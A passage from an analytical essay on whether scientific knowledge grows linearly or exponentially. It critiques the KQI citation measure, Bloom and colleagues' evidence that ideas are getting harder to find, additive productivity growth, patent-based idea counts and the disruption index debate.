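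The fits for individual fields are less decisive than they look. In the earlier study, Fu and colleagues reported that a straight line accounted for at least 95% of the variation in KQI in 87% of fields between 1970 and 2020. But a straight line also accounts for about 95% of the variation in an exponential that grows sixfold. The literature grew fifteenfold over the same period, so this test can rule out exponential growth at that pace but not at a slower one. In 40 of the 311 fields, KQI growth visibly accelerated. The later study's direct comparison of linear and exponential fits is a better test.

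Kang and colleagues also found that 9.27% of the publications, about 20 million out of 213 million, carry 90.73% of the KQI. They conclude that the average new paper adds less and less knowledge. This conclusion isn't separate evidence, because it follows by arithmetic if KQI grows linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially.

The concentration also results largely from how the formula treats descent. In the five-paper network, B and C have three quarters of the KQI because D and E descend from them, and this would be true even if D contained the best idea. Low-scoring papers can still be necessary. Fu and colleagues report that when they removed some of them, some high-scoring papers dropped out of the top ranks.

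### Why KQI could hardly have grown exponentially

The physicist Xiangyi Meng, who wasn't involved in the research, called the linear growth "surprising" in Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024). He suspected that the true curve was a polynomial close to a straight line. The formula for KQI makes the result much less surprising. The derivation that follows is not in either of the two KQI papers, but it uses only their formula.

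Suppose first that every paper has just one reference. Pick one of the W citations at random and look at the paper it cites. The chance that this paper is B or a descendant of B is B's volume divided by W, and the same goes for every other paper. So the factor V/W in the formula is a probability, and the KQI of the whole network is an average. For each cited paper, it averages the sum of the logarithms along that paper's line of ancestors. If the volumes along the line are V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₙ for the cited paper itself, the sum is

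log₂(W/V₁) + log₂(V₁/V₂) + … + log₂(Vₙ₋₁/Vₙ) = log₂(W/Vₙ)

because everything in the middle cancels. A cited paper has a volume of at least 1, so no term in the average can exceed log₂ W, and neither can KQI. For 1.76 billion citations the ceiling is about 31 bits. Doubling the number of citations raises it by one bit. If citations double every fourteen years, the ceiling rises by one bit every fourteen years, which is a straight line.

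Real papers have many references, and this loosens the ceiling. The formula then splits each paper among all the chains of references that lead from it back to the beginning, and it takes extra bits to specify a chain. The exact result is

KQI = average of log₂(W/V) + average of the sum of log₂ r along a chain

where both averages run over citations, and each chain starts at the cited paper and picks one reference at random at every step. In the five-paper network the two terms are 1.16 and 0.20 bits. The second term can push KQI above log₂ W. Take ten generations of two papers, in which each paper cites both papers of the previous generation. There are 36 citations, so log₂ W is 5.2 bits, but KQI is 6.1. The figure of 31 bits is therefore not a strict limit for the real network.

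The extra term can't easily grow exponentially either, because every step along a chain of references goes back in time. If references are ten years old on average, the typical chain gets about one step longer each decade, or less if many chains end early at papers without recorded references. With sixteen references per paper, each step adds 4 bits, and doubling every reference list would add only one more. As long as scientists' citing habits change slowly, this term grows roughly linearly at most, however many papers they publish.

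So the linear result is largely built into the measure. KQI could have grown more slowly than linearly, but it could hardly have sustained exponential growth. If the average paper in 2020 had contained ten times as much knowledge as the average paper in 1920, with the same pattern of citations, KQI would have been the same. The chains in both the paper and patent networks lengthen as time passes, which helps explain why KQI also grew linearly for patents, even though the number of patents grew much more slowly than the number of papers.

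Fu and colleagues' own proof gives a different result because it wrongly drops a term as negligible. They model the literature as a growing network in which new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. They conclude that polynomial growth of the literature gives linear growth in KQI, while exponential growth would make KQI accelerate. But by their own equations, the dropped term exactly cancels the one they keep. When it is restored, the simplified version of KQI used in the proof grows as the logarithm of the number of citations, so it again grows linearly when the literature grows exponentially.

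KQI can't be used to decide whether knowledge grows linearly or exponentially, because its results would be almost the same in either case. It may well be a good way to rank papers, though, and a change in its slope may reflect how a field is reorganising itself.

### Sixty-one conjectures

Kang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't involve KQI. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and advice from experts, and measured the time between each conjecture and its proof. They averaged these times for each year with a proof, which gave 32 data points, and found no significant trend. They took this as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace.

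The sample leaves out conjectures that remained open or turned out to be false. If mathematicians solved the easy problems on schedule while the hard ones piled up, the list would contain only the easy ones, and the slowdown would not show. The waiting times also vary widely. Mathematicians proved the epsilon conjecture after three years, in 1990, and Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres after 387 years, in 1998. With 32 data points this noisy, a real trend could easily go unnoticed.

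Even a constant waiting time wouldn't show that knowledge grows linearly. Suppose mathematicians pose twice as many conjectures each decade as in the one before, and prove every one after thirty years. The number of proofs then also doubles each decade, but the waiting time stays the same because it measures only how old problems are when mathematicians solve them, not how many they solve.

The list has about ten proofs in each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, nearly twenty in the 2000s, and about ten in the 2010s. That looks much more like linear than exponential growth, and it is better evidence for the linear view than the waiting times are. But the list includes only conjectures famous enough to have a name, and recent proofs have had less time to be added. It also stops in 2019, well before the AI proofs of 2026.

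## The case that each researcher achieves less than before

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep increasing outputs such as the number of transistors on a chip or bushels of corn per acre. In nearly every case they have examined, it takes far more than it used to. Most of the evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that the American Economic Review published in revised form in 2020.

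### Growth as productivity times effort

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The equation must hold because it only rearranges the definition of research productivity. But the data can test whether research productivity stays constant, as many models of economic growth assume. In those models, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

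Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD by the economist Matt Clancy, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million when they earn $80,000. It has 1,000 "effective" researchers both times. Dividing by wages also allows for differences in talent. If firms hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to the number of effective researchers.

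The method could still exaggerate the rise in effort. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, so average earnings would understate how much a good researcher's wage has risen. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. This reduces the annual fall in research productivity by about one percentage point in each case, but the decline remains steep in most.

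Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, which would lower output per person even if ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising effort to the power of 3/4, so that an eighteenfold increase in researchers counts as only a ninefold one. This adjustment makes the decline smaller but doesn't remove it.

### The chip calculation

Moore's law is the simplest case because output hardly needs measuring. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuously compounded growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or 35% a year (a 41% rise from one year to the next). Over the same 43 years, research effort at the main chip firms and equipment makers rose by a factor of 18.

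| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip, per year | 35% | 35% |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity (growth ÷ effort) | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. The annual decline is ln 18 / 43, or 6.7%. Bloom and colleagues give 6.8%, because the exact increase was slightly more than eighteenfold. At that rate research productivity halves every ten years.

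If research productivity had stayed constant, eighteen times the effort would have produced eighteen times the growth rate, and by 2014 the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks. Nobody in the industry expected that, which may be a reason to question the benchmark, though it is what the growth models predict.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. Intel made many things besides denser chips, and semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight every firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rises only eightfold, while a broader definition gives a 26-fold rise. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the factor of 347 from counting Intel alone is misleading.

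Chip researchers also work on goals other than density, such as energy efficiency. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calculates that if researchers were as productive as ever, the share of chip research aimed at density must have fallen from 100% to about 5%. The share surely fell, but a drop that large is hard to believe.

### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

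Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation for other outputs. Some of their results are:

| Case | Years | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | 0.6 (it rose) |
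| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Firms' sales | three decades from 1980 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The crop figures depend heavily on what counts as research. The narrow definition covers only breeding and genetic modification to improve seeds. The broad one adds work on pesticides and herbicides, where spending rose much more slowly. Under the broad definition, the decline in research productivity for corn is 12-fold rather than 52-fold, and cotton research became more productive.

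In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count the publications or clinical trials on a disease as research effort, and the years of life saved as the output. Treating papers as effort fits the evidence that their number has grown mostly because the number of researchers has. In 1985, each clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

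The result is much weaker under some other measures. If every cancer paper counts as effort, not just the trials, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold over three decades. Productivity also rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling. Part of the later decline may come from success, because as fewer people die of a disease, fewer deaths are left to prevent.

The drug figures count all approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration equally, whether the drug was a blockbuster or a minor addition. Research productivity fell elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered.

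Because the case studies might be unusual, Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded US companies that report research spending. They used growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough sign of innovation, and found that growth per effective researcher fell in most of the companies. But companies tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find, and they left out decades in which a firm shrank. When they included the shrinking firms and treated them as growing by 1% a year, research productivity still fell almost eightfold. What's New Under the Sun reports that Boeing and Hünermund found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China.

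The same newsletter describes a study by Tamay Besiroglu (2020), who counted the authors publishing in each area of machine learning and tracked progress on standard tests. In computer vision, the number of authors rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up.

For the whole economy, the measure of research output is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every thirteen years. The effort figure includes spending on software, books and films, but counting researchers instead gives a similar result.

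The national figures matter because each product might run into limits while people keep inventing new ones. Engineers could exhaust steam power and move on to electricity, then to semiconductors, without progress slowing overall. If this were all that was happening, research productivity for the economy would have stayed constant. The product-level figures test the opposite possibility, that the growing number of researchers has merely spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues admit that one possibility remains open, that all the additional research went into improving existing products while the effort devoted to new ones stayed constant. They think this unlikely in a growing economy, and it does seem an odd way for firms to behave.

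Research productivity can decline fast even when ideas aren't running out fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it falls as a technology improves, in proportion to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology. So β is the rate at which research productivity declines divided by the rate at which the technology grows. It is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2, for chips and more than 3 for the US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry kept hiring and kept improving its product. But each percent of improvement made further progress harder by much less in chips than in anything else in the study, which is why forecasters who expect automated research to go quickly favor the chip case.

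### Why research might get harder

The obvious explanation is that people make the easiest discoveries first. As a simple model, suppose chemists test compounds at random, and only a compound better than every earlier one counts as progress. After 100 tests, the chance that the next compound is a new record is 1 in 101. After 1,000 tests, it is 1 in 1,001. To keep finding records at a steady pace, the chemists have to increase the number of tests exponentially. If each record beats the last by the same percentage on average, the quality of the best compound and the effort needed to improve it both grow exponentially, much as they have for computer chips.

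The model leaves out learning from earlier tests. Real chemists know roughly where to look, and a new instrument can let them make compounds that nobody could make before. So the model shows that the explanation can work, but not how quickly any particular field should get harder.

Benjamin Jones (2009) offers a different explanation, which he calls the burden of knowledge. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or specialise, which means they need collaborators. Jones found signs of both, as inventors were older when they obtained their first patent and research teams had grown.

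New theories can also make old learning unnecessary. After Kepler, astronomers no longer had to master Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles. Much accumulated knowledge is built into tools, so a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one. Researchers may also be getting older for reasons unrelated to how much they must learn, such as funding committees that favour established people. The trends in age and team size are consistent with Jones's explanation, but also with several others.

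Forecasts of automated research depend on which explanation is right. If the easy discoveries have already been made, an AI system will face the same difficulty as human researchers. But if the cause is that every new scientist has to spend twenty years learning, an AI system that can copy what it has learnt will largely avoid the problem.

Institutions may also be at fault. Clancy lists companies' retreat from basic science and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do research mainly to defend their markets. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that research in American manufacturing has become more effective but its results go out of date faster. On any of these accounts, research productivity can fall without ideas getting harder to find.

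### How scientists rate past discoveries

Chips and crops are technologies, but science itself has no measure like the transistor count. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen therefore asked scientists for their opinions and published the results in The Atlantic in 2018. According to their account of the method, quoted on the blog Nanopolitan (2018), they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field (the neutron, for instance) and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. They used the answers to estimate, for each decade, how likely a discovery from that decade was to be rated above one from another decade.

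Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when the field developed quantum mechanics. Chemists and life scientists rated discoveries from the second half of the century above those from the first, but their ratings showed no clear upward trend within the second half. Clancy concludes that, among discoveries made since the 1940s, there is no clear sign that scientists prefer the more recent ones.

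Constant ratings suggest a decline once we account for how many more scientists there were. If the prize committee picks the best few discoveries from a growing pool, the winners should get better. If they only stay as good, either the average discovery has become smaller or something else is holding back the best ones.

That argument depends on the ratings being able to rise. Nobel Prizes are limited in number, so if scientists made ten great discoveries a year instead of three, most of the extra ones would never appear in the survey. Physicists might also favour the neutron over a later discovery because they learned about it first in their textbooks and have had longer to see its consequences. The survey is decent evidence that the very best discoveries haven't become much better, but it is little help in estimating how many good ones there are.

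The results also stop at the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes by 2018, according to a passage by Collison and Nielsen reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They found this suggestive in itself. Clancy similarly calculates that before the 1970s, nearly 90% of the papers behind a prize had appeared in the previous twenty years, compared with about half today. But a backlog of deserving candidates would produce the same figures, and the prize committee can still move quickly. In 2020 it honoured the gene-editing method CRISPR within a decade of the main discovery.

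Other measures also suggest that each researcher achieves less than before. Cauwels and Sornette (2020), whose work Clancy reviews, counted the scientists whom two reference books treat as exceptional. As a share of the population, their number rose from 1750 to about 1950 and has fallen since. The fall could be because recent scientists haven't had time to become famous, or because large teams make it harder to single anyone out. Since the 1960s a falling share of citations has gone to recent papers, though mainly because scientists now cite many more old ones. Each of these trends can be explained without a decline in achievement, but the explanations are all different, which makes it a little harder to dismiss the whole set.

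### Percentages or amounts

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement. Many critics accept their data but reject this benchmark. Soon after the working paper appeared, Equitable Growth agreed in its *Should-Read* that ideas were getting harder to find by this measure, then asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Bloom and colleagues had already partly conceded the point, saying that in some ways a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

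Clancy finds considerable agreement that constant percentage growth has needed rising effort, and thinks the whole dispute is about whether that means ideas are harder to find. In an example he admits is simplified, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That was 1.5% growth when the yield was 100 bushels, but only 1% when it reached 150. Bloom and colleagues, who measure percentage growth, would conclude that research productivity fell, while someone who counts bushels would conclude that the same number of researchers achieved the same gain every year.

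The two measures are easy to convert. The amount added per year is the growth rate times the level, so the fall in research productivity measured in amounts is the fall measured in percentages, divided by the factor by which the level has risen. Applied to Bloom and colleagues' cases, this gives very different results:

| Case | Measured in percentages | Rise in the level | Measured in amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
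| Chips | fell 18-fold | 3 million-fold | rose about 160,000-fold |
| Corn, seed research | fell 52-fold | about twofold | fell about 26-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | fell 12-fold | about twofold | fell about 6-fold |
| Wheat, with crop protection | fell 3.8-fold | about twofold | fell about 2-fold |
| US economy | fell 41-fold | about threefold | fell about 14-fold |

(The rise for the economy assumes growth of 1.5% a year, the average that Bloom and colleagues cite, for seventy years.)

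The objection about units is right about chips, the most famous example, but mostly wrong about the other cases. Changing the unit reverses the chip result. It only weakens the results for corn yields and national productivity, which haven't grown enough for the difference between percentages and amounts to cancel the increase in effort. Bloom and colleagues already measured medical progress in amounts, as years of life saved and new drugs approved, because life expectancy has long risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade.

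Clancy's newsletter also defends the percentage benchmark itself. Growth models, he argues, already assume something very close to the linear view. Suppose each unit of real research spending R, which pays for laboratories as well as people, always adds the same amount to technology:

dA/dt = a · R

Effort S is spending divided by the wage w, so R = w · S. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = a · (w / A) · S

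If wages rise in step with technology, the ratio of wages to technology (w / A) is constant. A constant number of effective researchers then produces constant percentage growth, because a richer economy gives them better equipment each year. So when percentage growth per effective researcher falls, the amount added to technology per unit of real spending has also fallen.

This is a good argument for the economy as a whole, where wages and productivity rise roughly together, but it is much less convincing for a single product. Wages didn't rise by a factor of three million between 1971 and 2014, so for chips w / A fell sharply, and the equation gives no reason to expect constant percentage growth from constant effort.

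The newsletter also has a simpler defence. People are used to computers doubling in power every few years and harvests rising by a couple of bushels, and sustaining either trend has taken more and more research. That is true, and the study is probably most useful when read as a measure of how much more research it takes to maintain the progress people are used to, in whatever unit they count it.

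Alexey Guzey and co-authors (2021) criticise the study more broadly. According to Clancy, they argue that progress mostly consists of inventing new kinds of technology, which measures that follow one product miss. For example, people built cars instead of breeding ever faster horses, and telephones made some journeys unnecessary. Clancy replies that years of life saved do capture this kind of progress, because antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all count towards the same total, and research productivity fell by that measure too. Guzey and co-authors also reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. They have a point, since Clancy himself cites work that attributes part of its recent slowdown to consumers buying more services and Americans moving house less often.

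### Whether productivity grows by constant amounts

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, has taken the linear view furthest. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argued that total factor productivity has always grown by added amounts, and that economists were wrong to expect exponential growth. He and two co-authors have since tested this more formally in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026). They describe US productivity, set to 1 in 1947, as having risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% forty years later, when the level had doubled. On this view, the slowdown in productivity growth that economists have spent years trying to explain did not happen.

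Their main test compares how well an additive and an exponential model predict American productivity ten years ahead from each year's data. The data run from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the Second World War. They began by giving the exponential model a 90% weight and adjusted the weights according to how well each model predicted. Until the 1960s the data didn't show which model was better. By the end, nearly all the weight was on the additive model, whose typical error was about a third smaller. The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries.

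*Report likelihood ratios*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raised a good objection to Philippon's earlier paper. It found that a linear model made the US data since 1954 about 50 times as probable as an exponential model did. But productivity growth also became less erratic over that time, which favours the linear model for reasons unrelated to the trend. Once both models could allow for this, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would move someone from even odds to only 61% in favour of the linear model.

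Callum Jones and colleagues have partly answered this. They let the size of the random fluctuations change between periods in both models, and the additive model still did better. It also did better when they compared the forecasts by average error alone, which doesn't measure how well a model describes the fluctuations. The additive model probably describes the last ninety years better.

A straight line fits less well over longer periods. The American data need a line more than three times as steep after about 1930 as before, and Philippon finds earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can resemble an exponential over a long enough period. The LessWrong essay compared the two models on British income since the thirteenth century, allowing both the same breaks. The exponential fitted far better, though the essay's author warned that the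 margin was so large it might reflect a mistake in his calculation. Neither model can predict when the next break will come.

Even if productivity grows by constant amounts, each researcher is achieving less than before. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the amount added to productivity each year has stayed roughly the same. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that their model doesn't solve this puzzle, but they doubt the effort figures, because formal research budgets cover only part of innovation and records from before the Second World War are poor. Some of the increase may be tinkering that moved from workshops into research departments. For that to explain the whole increase, though, unrecorded research in the 1930s would have to have been at least 22 times as large as recorded research.

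## The case that the decline lies in the measures or the market

Bloom and colleagues inferred how many ideas researchers had from how fast chips, crops and national productivity improved. An article in the magazine Asterisk explains how this inference could go wrong. If breeders develop better seeds every year but farmers are slow to buy them, yields stagnate and the research looks unproductive.

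To learn about ideas, researchers have to count them separately. Economists have tried counting patents, and others have studied whether new papers and patents still displace old ones, but both groups ended up arguing about their measures.

### Patents per research dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US patents from 1977 to 2021 to the Census Bureau's records of private American firms with employees. They found the same gap as Bloom and colleagues. Inflation-adjusted research spending roughly tripled, but sales per worker grew no faster than before. They then asked separately how many patents firms get for their research and how much firms grow when they get patents.

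Patents per research dollar rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than researchers' wages and consider this the cautious choice. Wages rose faster than prices, so adjusting for wages would have made the increase larger.

The result depends on including every firm. Among publicly traded companies, which economists often study because they publish accounts, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But those companies' share of American patents also fell, from 63% to 55%, as smaller firms and firms outside manufacturing patented more.

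Fort and colleagues also estimated that a 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more by the 2010s. Even at the later rate, doubling the budget adds only about 40% more patents, but extra spending seems to work at least as well as it used to.

They grant that one of their tests gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find. They checked whether firms got fewer patents over time for given research inputs, using 18 combinations of measures. Only two showed a clear decline, but one of those was the most obvious combination, plain patents against plain research spending. Part of that decline may offset the stronger response to spending, since the model estimates both at once.

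Units are a problem here too, because patents per dollar is an amount, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth. If patents per dollar rose by half, the growth rate of the patent stock per dollar fell unless the stock grew by half or less. Such slow growth is unlikely, because spending tripled, so firms were getting more than four times as many patents a year by the end. Research productivity in percentages may well have fallen in these data too. The study is evidence against a stronger claim, that a dollar of research now buys fewer new ideas, provided that patents are a fair count of ideas.

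### Finding breakthroughs in the text

Patent counts can inflate in the same way as paper counts. A company can spread one invention over several patents, or patent minor variations to keep competitors out.

Fort and colleagues therefore also count breakthrough patents, using a method that Bryan Kelly and co-authors published in 2021. The method identifies patents whose text resembles later patents more than earlier ones. A program measures how similar a patent's text is to patents from the five years before it and the five years after, then divides the later similarity by the earlier.

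Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1. A patent for another corkscrew might score 0.3 against both earlier and later patents, which gives a ratio of 1. The first patent on a new technology might score only 0.1 against earlier patents, because hardly anyone had used its vocabulary, and 0.4 against later ones that used the same vocabulary, which gives a ratio of 4. Fort and colleagues adjust for differences between years and call a patent a breakthrough if it then ranks in the top 5% of all patents from 1836 to 2021. According to Asterisk, high-scoring patents include those for the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food.

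Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell sharply, but still ended above their starting level. They also ended higher among publicly traded companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%. The counts stop in 2011 because the method needs five years of later patents.

This mostly answers the worry about trivial patents, since a minor variation reads like the patents before it. It works less well when a company splits one breakthrough into four patents, because all four use the new vocabulary and may qualify.

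The adjustment for the year creates another weakness. It compares each patent with the average for its own year, which is sensible because language changes. But if firms file many trivial patents, that average falls and the year's good patents stand out more, so the count of breakthroughs can rise without any more good inventions. If all patents got worse together, the adjustment would hide the decline.

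Fort and colleagues have two other defences. They count citations from other firms' patents, which also rose relative to spending before levelling off in the last decade. They also argue that if patents had become less substantial, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, but it became stronger. In 1977–82, a patent stock that grew 10 percentage points faster was associated with sales per worker growing 1.2 points faster, and by 2012–17 the figure was 3.7 points. This is probably their best answer, although thriving firms can also afford more patent lawyers, so the patents needn't have caused the growth.

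### Where the growth went

If firms kept finding ideas, something else must have held growth back. Fort and colleagues estimate that patents account for about a quarter of the sales growth of patenting firms between 1977 and 2017. Patents contributed positively even between 2007 and 2012, when those firms' sales fell. But the growth in sales per worker that wasn't explained by a firm's patents, size or age declined from the 1990s onwards. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily between firms, but they haven't tested this.

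An article in Asterisk attributes the decline to markets. An economy's productivity is an average over firms, weighted by their size, so it grows more slowly if more productive firms can't expand. Suppose two firms of equal size have productivities of 100 and 150, an average of 125. If both improve by 10%, so does the average. But if the weaker firm also grows to 60% of the market, the average rises by less than 6%. Ryan Decker and co-authors, whose work the article cites, found that roughly this happened in the United States, where firms improved at the old rate but the less productive ones gained market share.

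Patent values are weaker evidence for the market explanation. An earlier version of the patent study found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, and Asterisk concludes that markets reward good technology less than they used to. But patent inflation would also lower the average value. If firms get one and a half times as many patents out of the same ideas, each patent should be worth a third less.

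*The Rising Returns to R&D* attributes the faster obsolescence it found in American manufacturing to competition. Each firm's research became more effective between 1976 and 2018, but so did its rivals' research, which made the firm's innovations go out of date sooner. Suppose a firm's know-how loses 15% of its value every year. The firm then has to spend $15 million a year to maintain a stock of know-how worth $100 million. If better competing products raise the loss to 30%, it has to spend $30 million. An economist who saw only the spending and the growth would conclude that research had become half as productive.

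This explains low growth in individual firms better than low growth in the whole economy. When one company's better pump displaces another's, customers still get the better pump. Faster obsolescence should slow the economy only if rivals largely duplicate each other's work, or if each new product is only slightly better than the one it replaces. The second possibility is close to the claim that ideas have become harder to find. Manufacturers received only 30% of patents by the 2010s, by Fort and colleagues' count, so results for manufacturing may not hold elsewhere.

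The market explanation also accounts poorly for some of the cases Bloom and colleagues studied. Weak competition might explain why national productivity grew slowly, but the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip hardly depends on which firms gain market share.

### The disruption index

Scientific papers have no sales figures, so researchers look at whether later authors still need the older work. The disruption index, or CD index, is the usual measure. Take a paper P that cites two older papers. Over the next five years, six papers cite P but neither of the older ones, two cite P together with at least one of them, and four cite the older papers but not P. The formula is

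CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of papers that cite only P, B is the number that cite both P and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. Here the score is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. A score of 1 means that everyone who cites P ignores what it built on, and a score of −1 means that everyone cites them together.

The score depends heavily on reference lists. In every row of the table, P has the same content and eight later papers cite it.

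| Situation | Cite only P (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its references (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| The database loses P's reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P has a much longer reference list | 6 | 2 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Later papers have longer lists too | 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 |

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive. According to The Economist, they scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) put the reported fall in disruptiveness at around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to values close to zero.

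The finding concerns average disruptiveness, which can fall even if the number of disruptive papers does not. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Li and co-authors (2025) of 41 million papers. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same. If that is right, highly disruptive papers have accumulated linearly while the literature grew exponentially, and each researcher's chance of writing one has fallen steeply.

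### Papers without references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that the decline comes mostly from faulty records. A paper without recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it (see the second row of the table). They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score in the 2023 data. A bug in the plotting software had left these out of the published charts of score distributions, but Park and his co-authors had included them in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

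These records make up only 4.3% of the papers, but they can produce the whole trend because most other papers score close to zero. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) reports an average score of 0.040 for papers. If 4.3% of papers score 1, they contribute 0.043 to the average, so the other 95.7% must average about zero. For patents, the average is 0.123 and the top-scoring records contribute 0.049 of it, which is consistent with the patent decline shrinking but not vanishing. If the share of papers with the maximum score fell from 10% to 1% because databases improved, the average would fall by about 90% even if science had not changed.

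To find out whether the references were really missing, Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers and 100 such patents. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

The check on papers is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2023 study mainly used Web of Science, which is closed, so Holst and colleagues drew their sample of papers from the open database SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 papers in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The 2023 study had excluded the other three. SciSciNet also contains much that isn't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 24 Curious George picture books, none of which has references. Park and colleagues estimate that such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself explain why papers without references became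 rarer in SciSciNet.

They also object to removing every paper without references, because some of those papers started something new. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper on quantum entanglement cited nothing, and neither did Gabor's on holography. But a few famous examples don't show that most of the 972,161 papers are like them.

In the most important part of the reply, Park and colleagues apply the critics' own statistical model to the original data. The model treats papers without references as a separate group, and it still gives a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this fall to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131.

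This can be true even though the decline nearly vanishes from the critics' chart. The chart shows how the scores of the remaining papers changed. The model also adjusts for changes in citing habits, such as the length of reference lists, to estimate how scores would have changed if those habits had stayed the same. Its estimate is only as good as those adjustments. Park and colleagues stress that the decline is statistically significant, but with 22 million papers almost any trend would be.

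They also report that the average paper in SciSciNet fell by 15.5 percentile points even when papers with no references are excluded. Percentiles make the change look bigger than it is because the scores are tightly bunched. By their figures, adding 0.082 to a median paper's score would lift it to the 93rd percentile. Scores probably did fall among papers with references, but by much less than the 2023 figures suggested.

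### Longer reference lists

*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) raised a different objection, which would hold even with perfect records. Citation inflation is the growth in the total number of references as scientists write more papers and cite more in each. *The Memory of Science*, which Petersen also worked on, found that references per paper grew by 1.8% a year, more than doubling between 1965 and 2012. The total number of references doubled about every twelve years.

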